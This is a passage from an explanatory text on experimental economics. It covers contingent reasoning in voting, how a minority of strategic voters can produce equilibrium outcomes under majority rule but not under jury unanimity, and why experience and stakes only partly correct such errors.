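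Uncertainty also makes contingent reasoning harder. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, found that it accounts for a substantial part of people's difficulty, apart from the number of cases they have to consider. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) proposes that people follow only short chains of inference from what they know, and offers this as the same explanation for experiments on voting, auctions and asset prices. In all these settings, people come closer to the rational choice when they observe the relevant fact before acting.

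This adds to the case for a straw vote or poll, which lets voters see evidence they would otherwise have to infer from a hypothetical tie.

### When groups do better than their members

Many voting experiments have produced group results close to equilibrium, and some individuals seem to reason from being pivotal. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that a large share of subjects voted as if they reasoned this way in several variants of the jury game. In another variant, subjects largely failed to vote that way, perhaps because the other voters' strategies were counterintuitive.

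Group results can match equilibrium even if most voters never think about ties. Suppose four-fifths of the 21 residents on Ann's street always vote sincerely and the other fifth reason strategically. In equilibrium, 9 per cent of those who see a near miss vote against it. The strategic residents can cast all of these votes by doing so 45 per cent of the time, and the group then chooses correctly as often as if everyone were strategic.

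A few strategic voters can produce the equilibrium outcome only if the rule requires few insincere votes. In the unanimous jury of six, equilibrium requires 65 per cent of jurors with innocent signals to vote to convict. If a fifth of jurors are strategic and the rest sincere, at most 20 per cent do so, and the jury convicts an innocent defendant at most 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent in equilibrium. A good fit under majority rule is therefore weak evidence of how individuals reason, and unanimity provides a much stronger test.

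Experience helps some people but leaves many unchanged. In the feedback version of the computer vote, the share of strategic students levelled off near one half. According to Esponda and Vespa's online appendix, the results were no better when another 59 students faced the same jar and rule in every round, with the full history on screen, and 49 per cent were strategic by round 40. The computers would have split in about seven of 45 such rounds, and in each split a vote for Red lost and a vote for Blue would have won.

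Voters learn even less from real elections. They see the totals, but they rarely learn what evidence other voters had or how the losing option would have turned out. Eyster and Rabin suggest that fully cursed behaviour is a natural long-run result when people see what earlier players did but not the payoffs they received. Committees that meet often and later find out whether they were right, such as hiring panels, have a better chance of learning.

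Small stakes alone do not explain the mistakes, though larger stakes might make people think harder. In one part of the sequential experiment, students recommended a vote for a partner to use if the computers split. Most rounds would not produce a split, so each recommendation was worth little on average, yet about 80 per cent of the students learned to give the right one. High stakes do not always remove such errors either. Eyster and Rabin cite a 1987 study of auctions for oil and gas leases by Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau, in which 13 of 18 firms would have earned more by cutting all their bids by a constant factor. A voter in a large election has little reason to work out what a tie would mean because, unlike an oil company, she hardly ever loses anything by getting it wrong.
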